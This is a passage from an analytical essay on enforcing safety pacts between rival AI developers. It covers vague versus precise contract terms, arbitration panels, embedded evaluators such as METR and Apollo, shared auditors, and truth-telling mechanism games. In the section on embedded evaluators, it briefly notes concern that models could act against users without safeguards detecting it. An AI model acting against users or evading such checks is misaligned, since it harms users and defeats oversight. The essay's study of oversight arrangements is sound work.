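The parties could also write a standard for measuring effort into the clause. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a surgical robotics startup, in 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash, plus up to $2.35 billion if Auris's devices reached regulatory milestones. It promised to give those devices the same commercially reasonable efforts it would give a "priority" device. It then "effectively shelved" one of the two product lines, and none of the milestones was met, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (2026). Delaware's courts found that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise and committed fraud, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented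 Auris's former shareholders.

### Paying to draft or paying to litigate

Scott and Triantis explain vague terms as a tradeoff between the cost of drafting a contract and the cost of enforcing it. A precise term, or rule, costs more to write because the parties have to foresee what will matter and agree on how to measure it. A vague term, or standard, costs more to enforce because a court has to choose the measures before it can apply them. If a contract requires a ten-pound widget, the court only has to determine the widget's weight, but if it requires a widget of merchantable quality, the parties will also dispute whether weight matters.

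The parties always pay for drafting, but they pay for litigation only if a dispute reaches court. Suppose that a detailed list of safeguards would cost North and South $3 million to negotiate and $2 million to litigate. A promise of reasonable safeguards would cost $200,000 to negotiate and $10 million to litigate. If they put the probability of a lawsuit at 10%, the list costs $3.2 million on average and the vague promise $1.2 million. The list becomes cheaper once the probability passes 35%.

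Most contracts mix rules and standards. Scott and Triantis expect contracts to use rules where a measure will stay accurate whatever happens, and standards where the right measure depends on events. In a pact, that would suggest a rule for when auditors may enter the building and a standard for how a company protects a model that hasn't been built yet.

Parties can also make litigation cheaper by deciding who must prove what. A legal presumption shifts the burden of proof once one side proves a simpler fact. If a shipper proves that goods were sound when the first railroad took them and damaged when the last one delivered them, courts presume that the last railroad did the damage unless it can show otherwise. The shipper can hardly know where the damage happened, and the railroad is better placed to find out.

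### Vague on purpose

Drafting costs can't fully explain vague terms in deals worth billions. A company that agrees to buy another usually keeps the right to walk away after a "material adverse change" in the target's business. The parties could easily define this as, for example, a 20% fall in revenue, and commentators urge them to after financial shocks. They rarely do, although they specify the fee for walking away to the dollar.

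Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, argue that the cost of a lawsuit can be useful because it discourages weak claims. Suppose that, under a vague standard, a court judges North's safeguards correctly 70% of the time, that South would collect $100 million if it won, and that suing costs South $40 million. If North was careless, South expects to gain 70 − 40 = $30 million by suing. If North was careful, South expects 30 − 40 = −$10 million and does not sue. North therefore expects to pay $70 million in damages if it is careless and nothing if it is careful. A precise measure that is right 80% of the time and free to enforce gives North less incentive to be careful. North would expect to pay $80 million if careless and $20 million if careful, a difference of $60 million instead of $70 million.

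This works only if South knows whether North was careless, as it does when carelessness is observable but unverifiable. It fails for the many facts about AI development that rivals never see. It also assumes that South sues for the money. If a trial is worth more than $10 million to South because it distracts North's managers or exposes its plans, South will sue even if North was careful.

Vague terms also protect secrets. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, recommends a vague term whenever a precise one would reveal important confidential information. A pact that described each safeguard in detail would show attackers what they had to get past.

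### North's safety work under a rule and under a standard

The table compares the pact's 20% rule with a promise of "reasonable safeguards". Its verdicts are estimates that assume an audit can measure North's share of compute to within about six percentage points.

| What North did | 20% rule | Reasonable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Spent 20%, mostly on wasteful experiments, and left a known flaw open | Kept | Probably broken |
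| Spent 10% and fixed every serious flaw it found | Broken | Probably kept |
| Spent 15% and tested a little less than before | Too close to prove | Too close to prove |
| Spent 2% and ignored its own staff's warnings | Broken | Broken |

The standard works better than the share of compute in the first two rows, where that share is a poor guide to safety. In the third row, neither helps much. A judge can compare North's conduct with what other developers do, with its internal records and with the care it takes over its own products. Those comparisons will expose a company that gave up, as Falstaff did, but they won't distinguish good work from slightly worse work, and each side's experts would defend the verdict that side wanted.

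The earlier spending model shows the effect of this blind spot. Suppose each company has promised 5, damages are 20, and a court becomes more likely to find a breach as spending falls.

| North's spending | What North saves | Chance that a court finds a breach | Net effect on North |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5% | −1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10% | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | −1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 60% | −7.5 |

North settles at 4. If South does the same, each is left with 12 before legal costs, compared with 12.5 if both kept their word exactly and 8 with no pact. A clause that lets moderate slackening go unpunished therefore still recovers most of what the companies would otherwise lose, provided courts are reasonably good at recognizing neglect. Damages of 60 would bring North up to 5. Scott and Triantis note that a party may do more than it promised, to leave a margin for the court's mistakes.

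### The wording of recent frameworks and laws

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company released a highly capable model. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have approached that duty much as the judges approached Falstaff's promise of best efforts.

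The amended New York law, like California's, instead holds a developer to the safety framework that it publishes. Whether this replaces a standard with a rule depends on what the company writes. A regulator can check a promise to test every model before release, but a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk leaves the regulator to interpret a vague standard again, now in words the company chose. The Illinois auditors' test, "substantially complied", adds a second vague standard.

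### Whose custom could a court consult?

The judge in *Bloor* could compare Ballantine with the rest of a large industry, and for damages he used two similar cheap beers sold in the Northeast. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and if South sues North, one of the few available for comparison is the plaintiff. Even large, old trades may offer little guidance. Park cites Lisa Bernstein's research on the hay and grain trades, where merchants rarely agreed on what common contract terms meant.

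Practice also changes faster than courts decide cases. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris in 2019 and lost at trial in 2024, and the final judgment came in 2026. AI's share of the research at Anthropic grew so quickly in 2026 that the same oversight could have been careful in February and reckless by August. A judge in 2032 would have to reconstruct what a sensible developer knew in a particular month of 2026.

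The deepest problem is that the companies being judged create the custom they are judged by. If they all cut testing to three days, three days becomes normal. OpenAI allowed for something like this in its 2025 framework, saying that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under American accident law, however, a court can reject an industry's custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind. A judge could reach the same conclusion about AI developers, though overruling the world's few experts on frontier models takes more confidence than recognizing that a tugboat needs a radio.

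A pact can judge a company by its own conduct instead of by industry custom, as the Auris contract did. North could promise to guard dangerous models at least as well as it guards its own unreleased product plans. A court could check this from North's records, regardless of what other developers did. But a company careless with its own secrets would owe little. In *Bloor*, Falstaff argued that its cuts had hurt both brands equally, and Miller notes that the trial judge thought this would be no defense even if true.

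California's SB 53 points to another source by requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Standards bodies can include people who don't work for the developers, so a court that relied on their standards would at least have an outside reference, though one that develops slowly.

### What a lawsuit would bring out

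Under a 20% rule, South could demand North's job logs and little else. Under a promise of reasonable safeguards, almost any document about risk becomes relevant, including test plans, staff warnings and emails about whether managers wanted to find problems. This is the best argument for such clauses, because those emails may be the only evidence that a company made just a token effort. Miller adds that what counts as best efforts is usually a question of fact, so defendants tend to fail when they try to end these cases before trial. The prospect of disclosure may also explain why long-term partners who could punish each other by ending the relationship still write vague clauses that they can take to court, a puzzle that Baker and Choi (2015) raise in *Contract's Role in Relational Contract*.

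Disclosure can also cause problems inside the company. Once managers know that a candid memo could lose them a lawsuit, they may tell staff to raise concerns by phone. North would then have fewer written records and probably worse safety work, since engineers learn from written accounts of what went wrong.

Parties can reduce these problems by combining a standard with a few provable triggers. A pact could require reasonable safeguards, with a presumption that they were inadequate if a company misses a test or leaves a written staff warning unanswered for 30 days. South would then have to prove only the trigger, and North would have to show that its safeguards were reasonable despite it. A company might discourage written warnings to avoid the trigger, so the pact would also need to protect staff who put their concerns in writing.

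## Can a private panel establish what a court cannot?

North and South could let a private panel, instead of a judge, decide what counts as reasonable safeguards. Their pact could name three people who have trained large models and make their decision final. American courts usually enforce such decisions without reconsidering the facts, so South would only have to show a judge that the panel had ruled against North, which would be verifiable even if North's conduct wasn't.

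It is harder to say whether the panel would get the facts right more often than a court, though its expertise should help. In the earlier $100 million dispute, the judge found a breach 60% of the time when there was one and 10% of the time when there wasn't, which made keeping the promise worth $50 million to North. If the panel's rates were 80% and 5%, keeping it would be worth $75 million.

A panel might also see evidence that never reaches a court. Suppose North's job logs would settle a $100 million dispute, but showing them to South's side would cost North $150 million in lost secrets. By the cost test, the disputed fact is unverifiable. It becomes verifiable if a panel reads the logs in private and the remaining risk of a leak costs North only $10 million. Judges can provide some of the same protection by sealing documents and showing them only to outside lawyers and experts. But a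 panel can't read records that don't exist, so it is also bound by Bull and Watson's rule that identical evidence must lead to identical outcomes.

### Merchants as judges

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, describes the Diamond Dealers Club in New York. Members must take their disputes to arbitrators who are fellow dealers, and the club can fine or expel a member who goes to court instead. The arbitrators rely on trade custom, common sense and some Jewish law rather than courtroom rules of evidence, and they needn't explain their decisions. Bernstein argued that they could estimate losses that a court would reject as speculative, such as the profit a dealer missed because a buyer broke a deal. The club keeps the award secret if the loser pays. Otherwise, it sends the loser's name and picture to diamond exchanges around the world, and a dealer whom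 nobody trusts gets little business.

The diamond arbitrators seem able to establish more than a judge could. *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (Bernstein, 1996) gives a contrary example from the grain trade. The arbitrators of the National Grain and Feed Association also come from within their trade, but they apply written contracts and trade rules strictly. They seldom let custom, or the parties' own past flexibility, override the text.

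Bernstein argues that merchants are lenient with one another as long as they expect to keep trading. A buyer may accept a late shipment in return for a small discount. If arbitrators treated this as a change to the contract, buyers would stop doing it. Merchants therefore want strict rules for the end of a relationship, which is usually when a case reaches arbitration. An association member who ignores an award risks expulsion, and the rest of the trade hears about it.

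She found much the same in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001). The cotton tribunals prefer clear rules to broad standards, and they leave to reputation many things that merchants can see but can't easily prove. News of bad conduct spreads through trade associations and, in Memphis, through the merchants' social lives.

Grain and cotton arbitrators could have judged whether a merchant had behaved decently, but they mostly decided narrower questions. A panel of AI engineers might also do best with narrow questions, such as whether North turned an inspector away or skipped a promised test. The argument for letting the panel judge more broadly is that rival developers see much less of each other's conduct than merchants do, so if the panel ignored the quality of North's safety work, bad work might not hurt North's reputation either.

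Several conditions helped the merchants' tribunals:

- Members traded with one another constantly, so expulsion was expensive.
- News of an unpaid award reached the people whose opinion mattered.
- The trades were large enough to supply arbitrators who understood a dispute but had no stake in it.
- Grain and cotton came in standard grades, so short rules could settle many disputes.
- Arbitration was cheaper and quicker than a lawsuit, and courts would enforce an award if necessary.

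Frontier developers meet few of these conditions. North doesn't sell to South, so if it were expelled from the pact it would lose only the benefits of the pact itself. Safeguards don't come in standard grades, and many of the few people who understand frontier training work for a developer or own shares in one.

### The panel that was to recognize AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI have tried putting a private panel into a contract. Their partnership was due to change once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Originally, OpenAI's own board decided when this had happened, although OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI because Microsoft's rights didn't extend to it. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had defined AGI as systems able to generate about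 $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of how intelligent a system is.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. In the announcement, they gave no test for AGI and didn't say who would choose the panel. Experts who disagree about what AGI means could have examined the same model and reached opposite verdicts.

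Six months later, the companies changed the deal again. OpenAI's payments will now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap. The April 2026 announcement didn't mention the panel, which had lost its main purpose. The companies had tried one side's discretion, then a proxy, then a panel, before settling on a date and a sum of money. Those are among the easiest terms to prove. Contract theorists would expect this shift, although the companies were also renegotiating other terms, including Microsoft's exclusive rights.

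### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators come closer to functioning as private inspectors. Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company first. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, notes that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than that.

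Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But in negotiations, both companies sought significant control over publication to protect trade secrets, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

Anthropic set out its terms two days after that story, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave a METR team employee-like access and compared the team's members to the examiners who work inside large banks. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

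In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

| Evaluator and host | Access | What it can publish | What the host controls |
|---|---|---|---|
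| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Its risk assessments | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | Redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings | Redactions and requests for delay |
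| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | One report, on released models only | Redactions, choice of staff, any further access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some of what it learns, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Redactions and requests for delay |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, which are the ones rivals know least about.

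Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An evaluator can therefore know something from people who were there but be unable to prove it, like South with North's former researchers.

Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits on its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", and it has already used this right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore not be able to tell whether the models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

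### A finding that nobody outside can recheck

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is the best example so far of what deep access can achieve. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, and forecasts for a future model. METR could publish its estimate that the pace had nearly doubled, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

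METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether any finding depended on that material. Its report includes a table of what it saw but couldn't describe. Bot Mutiny lists the main items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

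By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms let it veto publication or remove any part. But these METR reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the team studying acceleration had seen the company's most valuable secrets. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence, but it also gives the company more reason to keep that evidence private.

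South could use METR's conclusion only if it trusted METR, because it couldn't recalculate the figure itself. A judge might give the conclusion little weight, because METR couldn't answer a hostile lawyer's questions about the evidence without revealing what Anthropic had redacted. A pact could avoid this problem by making the evaluator's finding binding, so that a court would need to see only the finding. The members would then have to trust the evaluator before signing.

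Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views and judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that trade secrets will always prevent complete openness.

Doubts about an evaluator's independence matter more when it clears a company than when it accuses one. Suppose outsiders think it equally likely that North has or hasn't crossed a danger threshold, and a careful evaluator gets the answer right 90% of the time. If the evaluator clears North, the chance that North has crossed falls from 50% to 10%. But if there is a 30% chance that the evaluator would clear North whatever it found, the chance that North has crossed falls only to 28%. If the evaluator instead reports that North has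 crossed, the chance is still 90%, because an evaluator that always cleared North would never report this.

METR's finding was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public statement that the speed-up was less than a doubling, which counts in METR's favor. But Anthropic may not have minded the finding, since Amodei had been warning about the pace of progress for weeks and rapid progress also appeals to investors.

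Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which is the fact North and South's pact depends on. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. This broke no pact, but under a pact with a right of access, refusing the check would itself be a breach that is easy to prove.

### Finding, judging and punishing

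A tribunal finds out what happened, decides whether it broke a rule, and attaches a consequence. Embedded evaluators do only the first of these.

| Body | Who finds the facts | Who decides whether there was a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond Dealers Club | Arbitrators | The same arbitrators | An award, with public shaming or expulsion if the loser doesn't pay |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's panel, as announced | The panel | The panel, on whether OpenAI had built AGI | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft end |
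| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic, under its own policy | Whatever Anthropic chooses, plus publicity |
| OpenAI's four assessors | The assessors | OpenAI | Whatever OpenAI chooses, plus publicity |
| The 2023 shared-auditor proposal | The auditor | The auditor | Developers pause until the auditor lets them resume |

METR came close to acting as a judge when it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. But Anthropic applies its own policy, and METR's opinion doesn't bind it. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted report, so it can check the redacted evidence, but no rival would accept a committee of OpenAI's own foundation as a neutral judge.

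Keeping these jobs apart has advantages. Staff may talk more freely to an evaluator who can't fine their employer, and a company may let in an inspector whom it wouldn't accept as a judge. A pact could leave METR's role unchanged and send METR's findings to a separate panel. Without a panel, the findings can still influence customers, lawmakers and recruits, but only as far as the company lets evaluators publish them. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might bring the redacted material before people who can act on it.

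### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Diamond dealers elect their arbitrators, but an AI developer chooses who evaluates it and can decline to invite them back. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens (credit for using Anthropic's models), which it used mostly to analyze data. During the assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

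Other evaluators have different ties to their hosts. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve each person it sends. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Losing Anthropic as a client would make Accenture's investment harder to recover, which gives Accenture a reason not to displease it.

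These ties haven't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic agreed to revise the report. One example can't show how an evaluator would behave if a bad finding cost its host billions of dollars, and no current agreement attaches such a cost.

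A pact could weaken the host's influence by having all members pay into one fund and a neutral body assign the evaluators. North could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a recent job at South, but couldn't end an evaluator's contract over a report it disliked.

### One auditor for every developer

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes giving a single auditor most of the missing powers. Each developer would sign an agreement with this auditor, which would test all their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop developing and releasing it. The auditor would notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. No developer could resume without the auditor's permission.

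South would then receive a notice that North's model had failed, without seeing North's evidence. Every model would face the same tests and thresholds, so North couldn't claim that South had an easier examiner. Alaga and Schuett also thought using a third party might reduce the antitrust risk. In another version of their plan, the developers would sign a contract with one another, and an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, would settle disputes.

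They expected developers to hesitate before giving so much power to one auditor, since a pause could cost billions of dollars. They thought a developer might agree only if it trusted the auditor, the tests were reasonably objective and its main competitors joined, and perhaps not even then. Using several auditors would spread the power, but the auditors might disagree about what counts as dangerous. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test, because the pause would let it catch up.

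Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how it examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all within one month. So one body can investigate several rivals at once, at least with their cooperation. None of the four had agreed to pause in response to METR's findings at another.

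Developers' fear of leaks could now make a shared auditor harder to arrange. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied only to individuals, METR could send a separate team to each developer, but no team could compare its developer with the others. A panel could make that comparison if each team sent it an unredacted report, and it would publish only its rulings. Its members would know more about every developer's secrets than anyone else in the industry, so the pact would probably have to bar them from working for any developer for some years afterwards, and pay them enough to accept that.

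## Can rivals be made to report each other truthfully?

Economists have also studied a third party who, unlike a panel or an auditor, sees no records and relies only on what the parties say. In a message game, each party reports what it knows, and the reports determine who pays what. The designer sets the payments so that each party does best by telling the truth. If this worked, North could have to pay when South knows, but can't prove, that North spends only 10% of its compute on safety.

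### Reports from three observers

Suppose a third developer, East, joins the pact, and all three companies know what North spends. Each privately tells an arbitrator whether North kept its promise. The arbitrator acts on the majority answer and fines any company that disagrees with the other two $10 million. If North has cheated and each company expects the other two to say so, South would be fined for covering for North, and North couldn't change the outcome by denying the breach. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium.

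An agreed lie is also an equilibrium. If South and East each expect the other to accuse an innocent North, either would pay $10 million for defending North. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, describe the same flaw in a scheme that punishes everyone when the reports disagree. They doubt that people would settle on the truth simply because it is the obvious thing to agree on, since the reporters may all prefer a particular lie. For example, a team of employees who would rather shirk could choose the reports that let them.

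In 1977, Eric Maskin worked out when a single round of reports can rule out such lies. His solution gives a lone dissenter an extra option that would appeal only if the others were lying. Such an option exists only if the truth changes what somebody wants. Suppose that an outcome is right in situation A, and that nobody likes it any less, compared with the alternatives, in situation B. Then reports that produce it in A will also produce it in B, because anyone with no reason to change their report in A has none in B. A single round can therefore work only if the outcome is also right in B, a condition economists call Maskin monotonicity. The fine fails this condition because North wants to avoid it just as much when it has cheated as when it hasn't, and South wants the money equally in both cases. One round of reports therefore can't reliably ensure that North is fined only when it has cheated.

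Maskin's approach also works best with at least three reporters, because if there are only two and they disagree, there is no majority. In a dissertation on reporters who have to acquire their information, Larionov finds that three are enough if the designer can use payments, because the designer can then punish any inconsistent reports without working out who lied.

### A challenge and a test

Moore and Repullo got around Maskin's condition by having the parties move in turn. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the method with an example by Hart and Moore. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer. They want the price to equal that value, which no court can verify, so they sign a contract with three stages:

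1. The buyer announces 14 or 10. After an announcement of 14, the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
2. After an announcement of 10, the seller either accepts 10 as the price, which ends the game, or challenges.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and then chooses whether to buy the good for 6. If the buyer does, the seller receives both the 6 and the 9. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

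The table gives the buyer's payoff and then the seller's, counting the good as equally valuable to whoever wins the toss.

| What happens | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces 14 | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Buyer announces 10, no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Buyer announces 10, is challenged and buys for 6 | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| Buyer announces 10, is challenged and refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

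The game can be solved by working backward from the last stage. If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer loses 1 by buying and 2 by refusing, so it buys. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging a lie and only 10 by letting it pass. Since the buyer foresees the challenge, it announces 14 and gets 0 instead of −1. If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer loses 4 by refusing and 5 by buying, so it refuses. A false challenge would leave the seller with −4 instead of 10, so the seller accepts the honest announcement. In both cases the buyer tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

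The offer at 6 tests how much the buyer values the good. Buying is worth v − 6 to a buyer who values the good at v, and the coin toss is worth v/2. These are equal when v is 12, so a buyer who values the good at 14 buys and one who values it at 10 refuses. The fine doesn't affect this choice because the buyer has already paid it. If the contract also depends on the truth about the seller, a second round reverses the roles.

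A lying buyer might threaten to refuse the test to discourage a challenge. In a single round that threat could sustain the lie, but here the buyer would have to act against its own interest to carry it out. Moore and Repullo showed that such procedures can produce almost any outcome the parties want, as long as they can pay one another and, if there are only two of them, can also give up enough money to outsiders. They also noted that the parties may have to list every possible situation in advance, which would be hard for a pact about models that nobody has built yet.

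### What a past breach leaves behind

The test works because the buyer still values the good at 14 when choosing. But as Tirole argued about past effort, last year's safety spending may not affect what anyone wants now. If so, North would make the same choice in any test that offers only money and coin tosses, whether it had spent 10% or 20%, so the designer has to add an option that is worth more to a company that complied.

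A full inspection with a refund is such an option. Suppose, as in the earlier inspection example, that North gains $50 million by cheating, that an inspector finds a real breach 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time, and that the penalty is $200 million. The pact could then work like this:

1. Each year North either admits a breach and pays $60 million, or says that it complied.
2. If North says that it complied, South may challenge.
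3. A challenged North either pays $100 million to close the matter or opens its records to the inspector. If the inspector finds a breach, North pays the $200 million. If not, North pays nothing and gets back whatever the inspection cost it.

South receives $20 million if North pays to close the matter or if the inspector finds a breach. South forfeits $30 million if the inspector finds nothing. Any other money goes to a fund for safety research.

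A guilty North expects an inspection to cost it $160 million on average, so it would rather pay the $100 million. An innocent North expects to lose only $10 million and chooses the inspection. Any closing price between $10 million and $160 million would lead to the same choices. South gains $20 million by challenging a guilty North and loses $27.5 million on average by challenging an innocent one. A guilty North therefore expects a challenge and would do better to confess, but confessing costs more than it gained by cheating, so North doesn't cheat.

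With random checks, the same figures required an inspection about one year in three. Here the threat of inspection is enough, because South can use what it knows to decide when to call the inspector. But Bull and Watson's rule still applies, so if North's records would look the same whether or not it had broken the pact, no closing price can distinguish a guilty company from an innocent one.

Where neglect does have lasting effects, a test could use those instead. Suppose that carelessly guarded models have a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage next year and well-guarded ones have a 1% chance. When challenged, North could be required to either pay $50 million or promise to cover any damage. The promise would cost North $100 million on average if it had been careless and $10 million if it had been careful, so North would make it only if it had been careful. The test works only if North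 could afford to pay the $1 billion.

### Tearing up the contract

These schemes work only if the parties can't agree to cancel the fines. Suppose the buyer and seller in the example can cancel them and split the savings equally. The good is worth 14, the buyer has announced 10 and the seller has challenged. If the buyer refuses the test, each side owes the third party 9. They cancel the fines, and each ends up with 7 instead of −2. The buyer therefore refuses, since buying at the test price would leave it with −1. The seller expects to get 7 by challenging and 10 by letting the lie pass, so it never challenges, and the buyer can lie safely. If they can cancel only the seller's fine, each gets 2.5, so the buyer still refuses and the seller still doesn't challenge.

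*Direct Implementation with Evidence* revisits an example from Maskin and Moore (1999) in which a buyer refuses the good and then haggles, as South could with the option on North's tool. A fine for refusing would stop this, and because the buyer would pay it to the seller, canceling it would save the two nothing overall. But the court could impose the fine only if the seller had hard evidence of its investment.

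In the pact, a guilty North pays $100 million, with $20 million going to South and the rest to the fund. The two companies could bypass the fund by agreeing that North pays South $60 million to drop the matter. North gained $50 million by cheating, so it would lose only $10 million overall, and if South accepted $40 million, North would profit. To prevent this, the fund's trustees could have a legal right to their share from the moment South files a challenge, but North could still pay South not to file.

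### When each side might be mistaken

In the buyer's example, both sides know the value, and each knows that the other knows it. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues studied what happens if the two sides are only almost certain of this. Suppose each side sees a signal of the value. Only the seller's signal is wrong 2% of the time, and only the buyer's is wrong 0.02% of the time. Could the buyer still always tell the truth?

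If the buyer always reported truthfully, a seller who had seen a high signal and then heard "10" would conclude that the buyer had seen a low one. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, and the buyer's signal is far more reliable, the seller should be about 99% sure that the good is worth 10, so it wouldn't challenge the report. But then a buyer with a high signal could also say "10" without being challenged. Truth-telling therefore can't be an equilibrium, however small the seller's error rate is, as long as the buyer's is much smaller.

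Small doubts can also create a bad equilibrium in which the buyer always announces 10 and the seller never challenges. The seller doesn't challenge because it expects the buyer to refuse the test. The buyer would refuse because it would take an unexpected challenge as a sign that the seller had seen a low signal, and in this version both sides trust low signals more than high ones. Aghion and colleagues proved that any staged procedure with a finite number of moves has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubt if it is used to produce outcomes that fail Maskin monotonicity. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), this result made Maskin monotonicity the central condition again.

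*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that this range of doubts is too wide, because people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else. It therefore considers only doubts consistent with this assumption. The assumption fits a pact, since North knows its own spending best. But in the buyer's example, the seller backs down precisely because the buyer is better informed.

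South's doubts about North are much larger than 2%. Suppose South's evidence points to a breach in 80% of the years when North cheats and in 10% of the years when it doesn't. With the payments above, South should challenge only if it is at least 58% sure that North cheated. If North cheated in one year out of twenty, South would be only 30% sure after seeing evidence of a breach, so it would stay quiet, and North could then cheat more often. In equilibrium, North cheats in about 15% of years, and South challenges about 63% of the time when its evidence points to a breach. South has the same problem as the inspector, because successful deterrence makes it doubt its own evidence.

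### What people did in the laboratory

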